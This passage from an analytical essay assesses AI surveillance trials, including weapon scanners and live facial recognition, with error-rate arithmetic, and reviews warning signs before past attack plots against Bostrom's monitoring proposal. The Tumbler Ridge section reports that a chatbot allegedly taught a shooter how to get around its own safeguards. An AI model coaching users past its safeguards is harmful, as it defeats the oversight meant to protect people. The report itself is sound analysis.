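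TfL tested weapon detection only through simulation. A police firearms officer carried a handgun and a machete past the cameras while the station was closed. The system raised six weapon alerts over the year, probably all from these sessions, since TfL reports no real weapon incident. TfL was pleased with the results, but the detection rate can't be calculated without the number of times the officer displayed a weapon. The six alerts could be six detections out of six or out of 60. An officer displaying a weapon for the cameras in an empty station is also about the easiest test possible.

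TfL did check for misses in one case, fare evasion. Its team watched several hours of recordings, noted the fare dodgers the software had missed, and used those examples to improve it. Fare-evasion alerts then rose sharply, to more than 300 on some days, so the earlier version had probably been missing many fare dodgers. TfL could not have learned this from the alerts alone. This method works for fare evasion because a few hours of footage contain many examples of it.

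### Decisions since the French trial

The Comité d'évaluation did not recommend either ending or extending the experiment, because it considered that decision a political one. It warned that a trial limited to special events and very few products could not show whether AI surveillance is worthwhile in general. The organisations that had used the software wanted to continue, though one Paris police officer told the committee that it was perhaps something for the future but not for now.

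The government included an extension of the trial to 31 December 2027 in its bill for the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps. In the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a speaker supported the extension, saying the first trial had been too short, but noted that the new one would end before the Games began. In December 2025, Guitton, Bordes and colleagues (2025) proposed ending the new trial a year earlier (*Amendement N° CL45*), and Nosbé, Kerbrat and colleagues (2025) proposed removing it from the bill (*Amendement N° 247*). Both amendments failed.

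A separate security law, RIPOST, followed in 2026, and the Constitutional Council upheld almost all of it that summer. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that opposes these cameras, lists algorithmic video surveillance among the law's main measures in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026).

The 2024 results at Vaires are part of the case for using the cameras at the 2030 Winter Games. The French government's Olympics office expects those Games to need access control over large mountain areas without fences, where patrols cannot be everywhere. The 2024 results support this use more than they support cameras in busy stations. But another document from the Assemblée nationale warns that some lessons of 2024 do not carry over to 2030. Mountain weather is one reason to agree, because a system that had trouble with rain in Paris would need new tests in snow.

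Germany has tried something closer to action recognition. Mannheim started a pilot project in late 2018, and in 2023 Hamburg equipped a square, the Hansaplatz, for three months with software that looks for patterns of movement typical of crime. The interior ministry's note on both projects contains no error rates. If the cities also measured misses, their results would be more relevant to a search for dangerous behaviour than France's counts of people in closed areas.

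### Trials without an attack

No terrorist attack took place in front of the trial cameras in France or London, so neither trial could measure how well the software detects one. The lack of attacks also does not show that the cameras prevented any, and the same is true of airport checkpoints.

The document from the Assemblée nationale mentions sabotage of several high-speed railway lines during the night before the opening ceremony of the 2024 Games. The SNCF's trial cameras were in stations in the Paris region, so these attacks can't be used to judge how well the software recognises anything. But a trial that counts only what happens in view of its cameras will not record such an attack as a miss.

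Trials like these can measure the workload created by false and useless flags, because both are common in everyday footage. The RATP's trial ran on 300 video feeds for 20 days during the Olympics, or about 6,000 camera-days, and raised 2,085 flags, of which 14 were relevant. Public transport in the Paris region has more than 80,000 cameras. At the same rate, they would raise about 28,000 flags a day, about 190 of them relevant. If each flag took five minutes to check, checking them all would fill about 290 eight-hour shifts a day, and operators would find an average of less than one relevant flag per shift.

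This is a rough estimate, because the RATP chose its cameras and zones carefully and many of the region's cameras are on trains. A transport company might still accept this workload if it kept people off the tracks. For attacks, an operator would take on the same workload to catch an event they would almost certainly never see in their career, and the low-prevalence effect would make them more likely to dismiss it if it happened.

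Covert tests like those at airports could measure recall for some kinds of attack without waiting for a real one. Testers could leave harmless bags and carry replica weapons under safe conditions, then publish how many the software flagged and how many of those flags the operators acted on. Such tests would still cover only the last minutes of a plot. All eight of the French events happen in public once a danger is present, whereas the freedom tag would have to detect preparation in a private home or workshop.

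## Field records of weapon detection and face matching

A gun or a wanted person's face is a much more precise target than dangerous behaviour. For example, a person can usually check quickly whether an object is a gun. Schools, transport systems and police forces already use commercial products for both tasks. Face matching has produced very few false alerts relative to the number of people scanned, while weapon detectors have had a much more mixed record.

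### Scanners for hidden weapons

Ordinary cameras cannot reveal a weapon under a coat. Evolv sells walk-through scanners that are meant to tell weapons from harmless belongings, so that people don't have to empty their pockets. The New York police tried them at 20 subway stations in the summer of 2024. Eric Adams, then mayor, expected every turnstile to eventually be able to identify someone carrying a gun, according to CBS News. In 30 days and 2,749 scans, the police found 12 knives and no guns, and the scanners raised 118 false alerts, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*.

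The police reported a false-positive rate of 4.29 per cent of all scans. If each knife set off one alert and all other alerts were false, 118 of 130 alerts, or 91 per cent, were false. The police would not say whether the knives were illegal or tools that riders may carry, so anywhere from none to 12 of the alerts were worth acting on. At the 4.29 per cent rate, a million riders would set off about 43,000 false alerts.

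Finding no guns is weak evidence about recall, because nobody knows whether any guns went through. Even if the scanners caught every gun, finding none in 2,749 scans would, by the rule of three, be compatible with up to about one rider in 900 carrying one. The police also did not say how many riders refused a search.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Evolv in the same year, alleging that the company had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. The scanners were in more than 800 American schools, where they flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, they reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. In response, school officials raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50 per cent. It is unclear from the FTC's summary whether that means half of all the people scanned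 or half of all the alarms. In a school of 1,000 students, the first reading would mean about 500 needless searches each morning.

Evolv introduced a new setting in 2023 to find more knives, but warned that the scanners would still miss some and raise more false alarms, and might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand, steps that remove much of the scanners' advantage over metal detectors. The company denied wrongdoing, according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*. The proposed settlement barred it from misrepresenting its products' performance and let some schools cancel their contracts.

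### Cameras that look for drawn guns

Omnilert, another American company, sells software that looks for visible guns in video from ordinary security cameras. Public schools in Nashville, Tennessee, agreed to a two-year, $1 million contract for it in 2023, according to Gizmodo. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old shot two students at the city's Antioch High School, one fatally, and then killed himself. The software did not detect his pistol, a schools spokesman confirmed in Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025).

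Musa reported for CNN that school officials said the gunman was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible. A survivor later sued the company. According to WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, Omnilert blamed the schools' choice of which cameras to connect and pointed out that the same camera had raised an alert when police officers drew their guns after the first shots.

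Omnilert argues that the failure was in observing the gun, the first of the four steps to a catch, and not in recognising it. If so, a better model would not have helped, though more cameras might have. Either way, the school had no warning. The officers were not hiding their guns, so the alert for them shows only that the software could recognise a gun in plain view, as the firearm tests at Cannes and Willesden Green also showed. The district has since connected more cameras and added a second gun-detection system.

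In October 2025, Omnilert's software made the opposite mistake at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, taking a student's crumpled crisp packet for a gun. The district's security staff looked at the alert and cancelled it, but the principal did not know this and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the 16-year-old and searched him. Omnilert expressed regret but said the process had worked as intended, because the software is supposed to pass possible threats quickly to people who can check them.

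One miss and one false alarm are not enough to calculate an error rate. Calculating recall would require knowing how many guns came into view of the cameras. A district could find its false-alarm rate more easily, by counting its false alerts over a year. If it had 5,000 cameras and each raised one false alert every ten years, staff would receive 500 false alerts a year, and in most years there might be no real gun to detect.

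### How face matching works

Live facial recognition compares the faces in live video with a list of photographs, which British police call a watchlist. A network *f* turns each face into a feature vector, and the software scores a new face *x* by its similarity to the closest photograph *y*ⱼ on the list:

*s*(*x*) = maxⱼ sim(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*ⱼ))

If the score passes a threshold, the system alerts an officer, who compares the pictures and decides whether to approach the person.

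A face matcher flags a face only when it very closely matches a particular photograph on its watchlist, and hardly any passers-by look that much like someone on it. Video anomaly detection is nearly the opposite, because almost anything new can raise a flag.

Police in Western Australia tested live facial recognition between June and October 2026, with cameras on or near marked police vehicles. According to Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the system scanned 1,380,882 faces in 100 deployments and raised 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. The police made 122 arrests, spoke to 146 registered sex offenders and checked on the welfare of ten people. The watchlist held around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update.

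These outcomes and the nine errors add up to 287, which leaves at least five alerts unexplained. More alerts may be unexplained, because the categories can overlap. In the first week, 33 alerts produced 44 recorded outcomes, presumably because some of the people arrested were also registered sex offenders.

### Three ways to state the error rate

The police gave their error rate as 0.00065 per cent, which is the nine incorrect alerts divided by all the faces scanned. A passer-by therefore had about a one in 153,000 chance of setting off a false alert. Of the 292 alerts that officers received, nine were wrong, or 3.1 per cent.

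Bill Rowlings, chief executive of Civil Liberties Australia, accused the police of "severely gilding the lily", according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. Rowlings wanted to judge the system by how many of the 122 arrests end in convictions. Convictions would not measure the software's accuracy, since a court may acquit a person whom the software identified correctly. But the complaint about the police's figure is partly justified, because the error rate as a share of scans would have been only 0.02 per cent even if all 292 alerts had been wrong.

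The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), official guidance for British forces, also counts false alerts as a share of the people who pass the cameras. It suggests a limit of one in 1,000 for most situations. At that limit, the Australian trial would have produced about 1,380 false alerts alongside its 283 correct ones, and five alerts in six would have been wrong. The trial's actual false alert rate was about 150 times lower than the limit.

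### The same software in two crowds

The British Transport Police ran 18 deployments of live facial recognition at London railway stations between February and July 2026. *Six-Month Trial of Live Facial Recognition in London Railway Stations* (McKay, 2026) reports that they scanned more than half a million faces and received one alert, which was false. Big Brother Watch (2026) had reported the same result in June, in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*, when the total stood at over 330,000 faces. The trial cost about £321,000 and took nearly 100 hours of officers' time. The force replied that its officers had made arrests during the deployments, including for assault and theft, but none resulted directly from an alert.

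The Metropolitan Police scanned over 470,000 people with fixed cameras during a live facial recognition pilot in Croydon, south London. The pilot led to more than 170 arrests and produced one false alert, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

| Trial | Scans | False alerts | False alerts as a share of scans | False alerts as a share of all alerts |
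|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York subway (weapons) | 2,749 | 118 | 4.29% | About 91% |
| Western Australia (faces) | 1,380,882 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Croydon (faces) | Over 470,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | Under 1% |
| London railway stations (faces) | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

As a share of scans, false alerts were about equally rare in Croydon and at the stations. Both forces use NeoFace M40, an algorithm made by the Japanese company NEC, which Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) also named for its trial. Yet nearly all of Croydon's alerts were correct, while the stations' only alert was wrong. The difference is in the number of correct alerts, as Bayes' rule predicts when wanted people are common in one crowd and rare in another.

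Chance cannot explain the difference between the stations and Croydon. If the stations had produced correct alerts at the same rate as Croydon produced arrests, there would have been about 180. One likely reason is the watchlist, which the British Transport Police limited to people of interest to their own force and to photographs from their custody records. They also put up signs and offered other routes, so some wanted people may not have walked past, or the system may have missed some who did. The trial has since moved into the Underground, starting at Victoria in August, and the force extended it to November, according to British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.

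Even correct alerts do not always need a response. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists four deployments in early January that scanned about 61,000 faces against about 16,800 photographs. They raised 33 alerts, none of them false. Fifteen led to arrests and 14 to no action. A match may need no action if, for example, the person is obeying court restrictions.

### What the officer's check prevents

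Checking a face match is much easier than checking a flag for suspicious behaviour, because the officer can compare two pictures and then ask the person who they are. In Western Australia, the police commissioner said that none of the nine false alerts led to an arrest, but that officers questioned all nine people. Comparing the pictures had therefore not been enough to clear them. In 2024, officers held Shaun Thompson on the street for about 30 minutes after the Metropolitan Police's system misidentified him near London Bridge, according to City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*.

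False alerts may not fall evenly across ethnic groups. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in a year and counted ten false alerts, eight of them involving people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force said the imbalance was not statistically significant because the sample was so small. By a simple binomial test, that would be true only if black people made up at least about 44 per cent of those scanned. The cause could be the software or the watchlist, since a false alert requires a resemblance to somebody on the list.

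### Wanted people who walked past

Police discover that an alert was false as soon as they identify the person, but they don't find out when a wanted person walks past without triggering an alert. The Metropolitan Police's log records true alerts, false alerts, the size of the watchlist and the number of faces seen, but not misses.

The College of Policing calls the missing figure the true recognition rate, which is recall under another name:

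*R* = correct alerts for people on the list / times that people on the list passed the cameras

In ordinary use, nobody knows how many times people on the list walk past the cameras, so the college's guidance is to put police officers or staff on a separate test list and have them walk past. Sixty passes without a miss would support a claim that the system misses fewer than 5 per cent of passes. The claim would hold for wanted people only if the test photographs were as old and as poor as those on the real list. British Transport Police's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) acknowledges that custody pictures may be several years out of date, and that the risk of a failed match is greater when the person was young in the picture.

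A system that raises few false alerts may also miss more real threats. Western Australia's police chose what they call a conservative threshold, so that only strong matches would raise an alert. That helps explain why there were only nine errors, but it must also have made the system less likely to recognise wanted people in poor light or at an awkward angle. The number of wanted people it missed is unknown, as is the number of weapons the weapon detectors missed, though schools and transport companies could test the detectors by sending staff through with dummy weapons.

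### A photograph of an intention

Face matching can be so accurate partly because detectives and courts have already done the hardest part, which is deciding whom to look for and supplying a photograph of each person. Engineers can train the network on millions of pictures of people who have nothing to do with crime, because telling faces apart is the same task whoever the faces belong to. The police can then add a new suspect with a single picture, without retraining the network.

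The shortness of the list helps too. If the chance of a false match with any one photograph is *q*, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that an innocent passer-by matches somebody on a list of *W* people is:

*F* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵂ ≈ *Wq*, when *Wq* is small

With 4,000 people on the list, Western Australia's results imply a *q* of about one in 610 million. In the earlier example, the authorities would need a list of 10 million people to include all 100 plotters. With the same *q*, about one innocent passer-by in 60 would set off an alert. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the College of Policing says the size of the watchlist matters less than the size of the crowd. Operators could also raise the threshold, but they would then miss more of the people on the list.

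A search for unknown plotters has no photographs to start from. The nearest equivalent would be a recording or description of the dangerous activity, and for a new kind of attack neither may exist. Even if one did, it would match far more people than a photograph of a wanted man's face would, because everyone who works in a laboratory handles a pipette in much the same way. An officer can check a person's name against a document, but has no document for checking what that person intends to do.

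Even if software could judge intentions with as few false alarms as Western Australia's face matcher, judging a billion people once a day would produce about 2.4 million false flags a year, compared with 90 genuine ones in the worked example. The face matcher's error rate was low enough for its purpose because at least one scan in 4,900 was of somebody the police were looking for.

Face matching could still help to stop an attack by someone whom the authorities already suspect. But the British Transport Police state that their system cannot identify people who are not on a watchlist, so its recall for plotters has two parts:

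*R* = *P*(on the list) × *P*(recognised | on the list)

Intelligence agencies knew of only two of the 19 hijackers before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Perfect face-matching cameras at every airport, using a list of everyone the agencies knew about, would therefore have flagged at most those two, or 11 per cent. The cameras could have flagged the other 17 only if somebody had first noticed them in another way.

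## What past attack plots showed to those around them

In police files and news reports on past attacks, the first sign people noticed was usually something the plotter said or a connection to someone already under suspicion, and seldom a physical act of preparation. Before several of the worst attacks, someone in authority received a correct warning and did not act on it.

### What shooters let others see

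*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), written for the FBI, examined 63 people who opened fire in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013. The researchers began with 160 shootings, dropped those that grew out of a sudden quarrel, and kept only cases with police files full enough to describe the shooter's life. Two researchers independently coded each file on 104 variables, and a third helped them settle disagreements. The sample isn't typical, because these attacks killed more people on average than the 97 attacks the researchers left out.

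All 63 shooters had worried somebody, and they had shown an average of 4.7 kinds of concerning behaviour. People noticed this behaviour through what the shooter said in 95 per cent of cases, through physical actions in 86 per cent, through writing in 27 per cent and online in 16 per cent.

The figure for physical actions covers anything physical that made someone uneasy, so it is less promising for a camera than it looks. The study's list of concerning behaviours includes aggression, risk-taking and changes in weight, all of which are common among people who never attack anyone. Only 21 per cent of the shooters had handled guns, or shown an interest in them, in a way that seemed out of character.

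Preparation mostly looked like ordinary life. Forty per cent of the shooters legally bought a gun for the attack, and another 35 per cent already owned one. Only 14 per cent are known to have approached or watched their target beforehand, probably because 73 per cent already had a connection to the place. They were often workers or pupils there, so a camera would have recorded them going to work or school.

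Preparation was also often short. Among shooters whose preparation time is known, 54 per cent spent less than a week obtaining what they needed. If a system has a 10 per cent chance of flagging a plotter on any given day, as in the earlier example, it has a 47 per cent chance of flagging them at least once during six days of preparation. Planning took longer, and 77 per cent spent at least a week on it, but much of this planning happened in the shooter's head.

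Threat researchers call it "leakage" when someone reveals an intention to commit violence to a third party, deliberately or not. Of the 63 shooters, 35 leaked their intentions, including seven of the eight who were under 18. No bystander reported the leakage to the police. Silver and colleagues suggest that people feared overreacting or did not know what the police would do. For 26 shooters, somebody had reported other worrying behaviour to the police, but people most often responded by talking to the shooter directly.

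These figures are hard to turn into a detector because the study has almost no comparison with people who never attacked anyone. If one harmless person in 1,000 said something just as alarming, leakage would multiply the odds that someone is a plotter by 560. That is strong evidence, but with one plotter in 10 million people, it would raise the chance only to about one in 18,000. Silver and colleagues warn against using their findings as a checklist.

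### The clues that stopped plots

Studies of foiled plots show which signs were enough to make the authorities act. Strom, Hollywood and colleagues (2011), in *Building on Clues*, used public sources to collect 86 terrorist plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. All were meant to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. The authorities foiled 68 of them, and these were the first clues:

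| First clue | Foiled plots |
|---|---|
| Report of a specific plot | 29 |
| Link to known suspects or to earlier terrorist acts | 17 |
| Investigation of another crime | 12 |
| Suspicious activity | 10 |
| Total | 68 |

Twelve of the 29 reports were tips from the public, and in 12 others the plotter tried to recruit an undercover agent or informant. The "suspicious activity" row includes two plots first noticed through suspicious documents and two through extremist rants. Leaving aside crimes the police were already investigating, that leaves six plots in which the first clue was something a person was physically doing, such as paramilitary training. The first clue was surveillance of a target in one plot and stockpiling in none.

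Yet searches prompted by other clues often found stockpiles of weapons or materials, and these finds were among the most frequent reasons for opening a full investigation. Strom and colleagues could not explain why nobody had reported the stockpiles before the searches. Cameras in homes and garages might have recorded many of them, so these cases are some of the best historical evidence for continuous monitoring.

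Owning many guns is usually harmless. RAND's *What Warning Signs Look Like and Where They Have Come From* points out that hunters and collectors commonly own several weapons, and advises people to look for signs of intent together with signs of preparation. It leaves general traits such as mental health symptoms off its list of warning signs because they apply to many millions of Americans.

That advice draws on a larger study of mass attacks and plots in the United States between 1995 and 2020. According to RAND's *About the Mass Attacks Defense Toolkit*, the researchers combined 27 databases with their own searches and coded 640 cases that endangered, or were meant to endanger, at least four people in public. Irving, who wrote about the study for RAND, reports that the authorities or bystanders stopped more than half of the plots before anyone was hurt, and that tips from the public accounted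 for two-thirds of those successes. In one case, a grandmother read her grandson's plans to attack a school and called for help.

RAND's researchers also used machine learning to look for anything in the written case descriptions that predicted the number of casualties, but found nothing useful. Their best explanation of the models' results was that deadlier attacks had longer descriptions. A system trained on case histories to recognise plotters could make a similar mistake and learn how journalists write about attackers instead of how attackers behave.

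Whether a plotter talks about an attack depends partly on motive. *Fame-Seeking, Fixation, and Leakage* (Hagy, 2026) analysed 319 non-Islamist attackers who carried out domestic terrorist attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020. Those who wanted fame were about three times as likely as the others to threaten, announce or post about the attack, and those obsessed with mass violence were about seven times as likely.

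These ratios are less useful for prevention than they look, because the count includes posts made during the attack, such as livestreams. Hagy also filled gaps in the data with the most common answer for each question. Still, it makes sense that people who want credit for an attack talk about it. Somebody who cares only about the destruction has less reason to, and may be closer to Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". Only seven of the 86 plots that Strom and colleagues studied involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so findings about bombs and guns may not apply to the attacks Bostrom fears most.

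### Plots that nobody counted

Studies of foiled plots overstate how often plotters talk, because talking is a common way to get caught. Suppose 200 people plan attacks and half of them tell somebody. The police stop 60 of the 100 who talked and 10 of the 100 who kept quiet. Of the 70 plotters who were stopped, 60 had talked, or 86 per cent. Studies of completed attacks have the opposite bias, since only 40 of the 130 remaining plotters, or 31 per cent, had talked.

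The same bias may help explain why no bystander in the FBI study had reported leakage to the police. If a report leads to an arrest, the plotter never becomes an active shooter and so never enters the sample. The finding does not mean such reports are rare, and RAND's count of tips suggests they are often effective.

Plans that people abandon are even harder to count. Strom and colleagues expect their data to miss many plots that ended without intervention, as well as plots that intelligence agencies stopped in secret. According to a Belfer Center policy brief, several widely used public databases of terrorism leave out foiled attacks. Researchers have tried to fill this gap. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) covers 176 thwarted or failed plots against American targets, and *What We Know About Foiled and Failed Mass School Shootings* (Silva and Greene-Colozzi, 2022) covers plots against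 schools. But none of these collections will include a plan that one person considered and dropped without telling anyone.

If a monitoring system flags someone who was planning an attack but would have given up on their own, whether the flag counts as correct depends on whether the system is meant to detect plans or predict attacks. And if many people talk about violence and then drop the idea, such talk is weaker evidence of a coming attack than it appears when only attackers are studied.

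### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo killed commuters with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Nearly two years earlier, it had tried to start an anthrax epidemic from its headquarters in Tokyo's Kameido district. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reconstructs what the neighbours and officials saw.

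On 29 June 1993, five residents complained of a foul smell, which local environmental officials traced to the group's building. The next day there were 41 complaints, and officials asked to inspect the inside, but the group refused. On 1 July, neighbours reported loud noises and a mist coming from the roof, and officials received 118 complaints. They photographed the mist, then collected and refrigerated some of the fluid that had run down the building. After more pressure from residents, the group agreed on 2 July to stop and leave. When officials inspected the building two weeks later, the equipment was gone.

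The authorities had pictures of a biological attack in progress and a sample of the material, but they treated the incident as a nuisance because nobody suspected the group of making biological weapons. The public learned of the attack in 1996, after members had confessed, and no laboratory tested the sample for anthrax until 1999. Takahashi and colleagues found no sign that anyone had caught the disease.

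Better software for labelling actions would probably not have prevented this failure of recognition, because a correct label for the photographs would have been "mist rising from a roof". A microbiological test might have revealed the attack, but someone would first have needed a reason to order one. The strongest reason available was that the police already suspected the group of abducting former members and opponents.

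Cameras inside the building would have recorded far more. A defender of Bostrom's scheme could fairly say that the officials' main problem was that the group could refuse them entry, whereas people wearing freedom tags could not keep observers out. The conspiracy had many participants, and their tags would have recorded conversations as well as laboratory work. Software would have had difficulty identifying the purpose from the laboratory work alone, because harmless and dangerous procedures can involve the same movements. The conversations would have been much clearer evidence.

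Outsiders also learned most of what they know about the programme from members' own accounts. *Anthrax revisited* says that Japanese police and intelligence uncovered only a small part of it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a later study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), published by the American think tank CNAS. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* says the study relied on long interviews with important members, including some on death row.

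The warnings before the subway attack were much more direct. In April 1994, a group of lawyers who opposed the cult told the police about its leader's statements about sarin. Two months later, the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people. In July, neighbors of one of its compounds complained of a strange smell. The lawyers made another report in September, according to Hirata (2001), who belonged to their group and so had an interest in showing that the police had ignored it.

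By March 1995, the police were preparing to search the Aum cult's premises. In *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'*, Kakimi, a former National Police Agency official, recalls that he planned to choose the search date on 20 March, which turned out to be the day of the attack. The police searched two days later. Kakimi said the agency had not acted earlier because it lacked the evidence to arrest suspects in two cases of unlawful confinement, and that the Tokyo force, which had the people and equipment for a large search, joined the investigation late.

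The cult's earlier crimes had also given the police reason to look closely. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) lists murder, attempted murder, kidnappings and burglaries, going back almost to when the group gained legal recognition. After a lawyer who opposed the cult disappeared with his wife and baby son in 1989, police found an Aum badge in the family's home but not enough evidence for an arrest. Writers on the cult also blame divided jurisdictions and a reluctance to investigate a religious body. The police already had many complaints that were more specific than another suspicious-activity flag would have been.

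### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, acting alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and some of his colleagues never accepted the conclusion. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

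If the department was right, monitoring should have been easier in this case than in most, because only a small group of people had the necessary access and the authorities knew who they were. The laboratory's door records showed that Ivins had spent unusually long hours there at night in the weeks before the letters, but investigators saw the pattern as suspicious only after the attack. His job allowed him to be there, and a camera would have shown him handling anthrax, which was part of his normal work. An alert for unusual hours could have prompted a supervisor to ask why he was there, though researchers also work late when experiments require it.

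Ivins's words and medical records were more revealing. He had described paranoid thoughts in emails to a colleague, and a panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that he would have lost his security clearance if the army had properly examined his psychiatric history. The army could have checked that one person's records without filming anybody. Such a check would not have proved that he was planning an attack, and most people with a psychiatric history never harm anyone.

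### A chatbot account flagged before a shooting

Chatbot companies already monitor people continuously, although they scan text instead of video. One of these systems reportedly flagged the account of a person who later carried out one of Canada's deadliest mass shootings, at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

OpenAI has said that it identified and banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting. It says it considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. Several lawsuits instead allege that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia has also sued, alleging that the company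 flagged the conversations and failed to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

In both accounts, the software flagged the right person and people then considered what to do. The accounts differ on whether the reviewers misjudged the danger or their superiors rejected a correct judgement. Either way, the failure came after the flag, so a more accurate detector might have changed nothing unless it had also made the danger look more immediate.

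According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026), the province asserts in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, "could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but it depends on what the police would have done with the information. A call eight months before an attack may lead only to a conversation and a file, and police in Japan had received several warnings about Aum before it attacked.

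The monitoring also did not stop the shooter from getting help. The journalist Mark Follman published parts of the conversations in September and a longer investigation, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), in November. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), he found that the chatbot had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. A system that both monitors conversations and takes part in them can therefore make that monitoring harder.

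As with any detector, a lower threshold for calling the police would catch more future attackers but also report more people who would never attack. Suppose, using invented rates, that a billion people use chatbots, one in 100,000 of them writes something alarming each year, and ten of those people go on to attack. If the companies reported them all, the police would receive 10,000 reports a year, one in 1,000 of them about a future attacker. At ten hours a report, 56 investigators could check them all, which is cheap enough that cost alone is a poor reason for a high threshold. The main burden would fall on the other 9,990 people, because the police would look into something they had typed. Nobody outside the companies knows how close these rates are to the real ones, which the companies could publish without naming any user.

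### Correct warnings without a response

Strom and colleagues found that the authorities had some earlier clue in seven of the 18 plots that attackers carried out. In three of the seven, the attacker was already under investigation or supervision, or had aroused suspicion at an airport. In the other four, the authorities failed to follow up the clue fully or share it:

| Attack | What somebody knew | What happened to the warning |
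|---|---|---|
| Columbine High School, 1999 | One of the shooters had boasted online about building bombs | Police drew up an affidavit for a search warrant but never searched his home |
| 11 September 2001 | The CIA knew that two of the hijackers had travelled to the United States | It did not tell the FBI in time |
| Fort Hood, 2009 | The FBI had read an army officer's emails to a radical cleric | It decided that his research explained them |
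| Attempted airliner bombing, Christmas Day 2009 | The attacker's father had warned American officials about his son | They opened a file but did not add him to the screening database, because the information was not specific enough |

Fort Hood was the only case where the main error was in interpreting the evidence. A fuller record of the officer's life might have changed the FBI's mind. In the other three cases, officials knew something worth pursuing but did not pass it on or complete the next step. More surveillance would not have corrected those failures, and it could have made matters worse by adding to the reports waiting for attention.

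These failures are easier to see in hindsight. Strom and colleagues looked for missed clues in plots that ended in attacks, and they did not count similar clues about people who turned out to be harmless. An agency that followed up every report from a worried father and every boast about bombs would have caught more attackers, but it would also have investigated many more innocent people, and the study can't show how many.

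### Would a monitor have put the pieces together?

Most of the evidence from these histories suggests that warning signs lie mainly in words, records and relationships, which cameras miss. Shooters told friends and partners, terrorists tried to recruit people who were informants, and one man's emails and his laboratory's door log revealed more than a picture of him at work would have.

The clues may have come from friends and informants only because nobody was watching continuously. In the FBI study, people from an average of three different groups, such as family, friends and co-workers, had noticed something worrying about each shooter. Each person may have known only a part, while a monitor could have combined a remark to a friend with a gun purchase and a quarrel at work. Bostrom's tag also has microphones, so it would record most spoken leakage of an attacker's intent, and loyalty to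 a friend would not stop its software from reporting it.

That reply is a strong argument against the claim that monitoring would have found nothing. But it depends heavily on recording speech, and the past cases give little support to the idea that recognising actions would have been enough. Plotters who knew about the microphones would also have reason to say less, since the people in these studies who revealed their plans mostly did not expect a machine to be listening.

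The histories also don't show how many innocent people would display the same combination of signs. A friend who hears a threat often knows whether the speaker tends to joke, and a monitor would have to learn this about everyone. Researchers could measure the problem by applying the FBI's 104 variables to people who had made similar threats but never attacked anyone. RAND collected some false alarms, but it included only cases in which the police had made an arrest or gone beyond a preliminary investigation. This leaves out people whose friends heard something alarming and correctly ignored it, and a system that listened to everyone would flag many of them.
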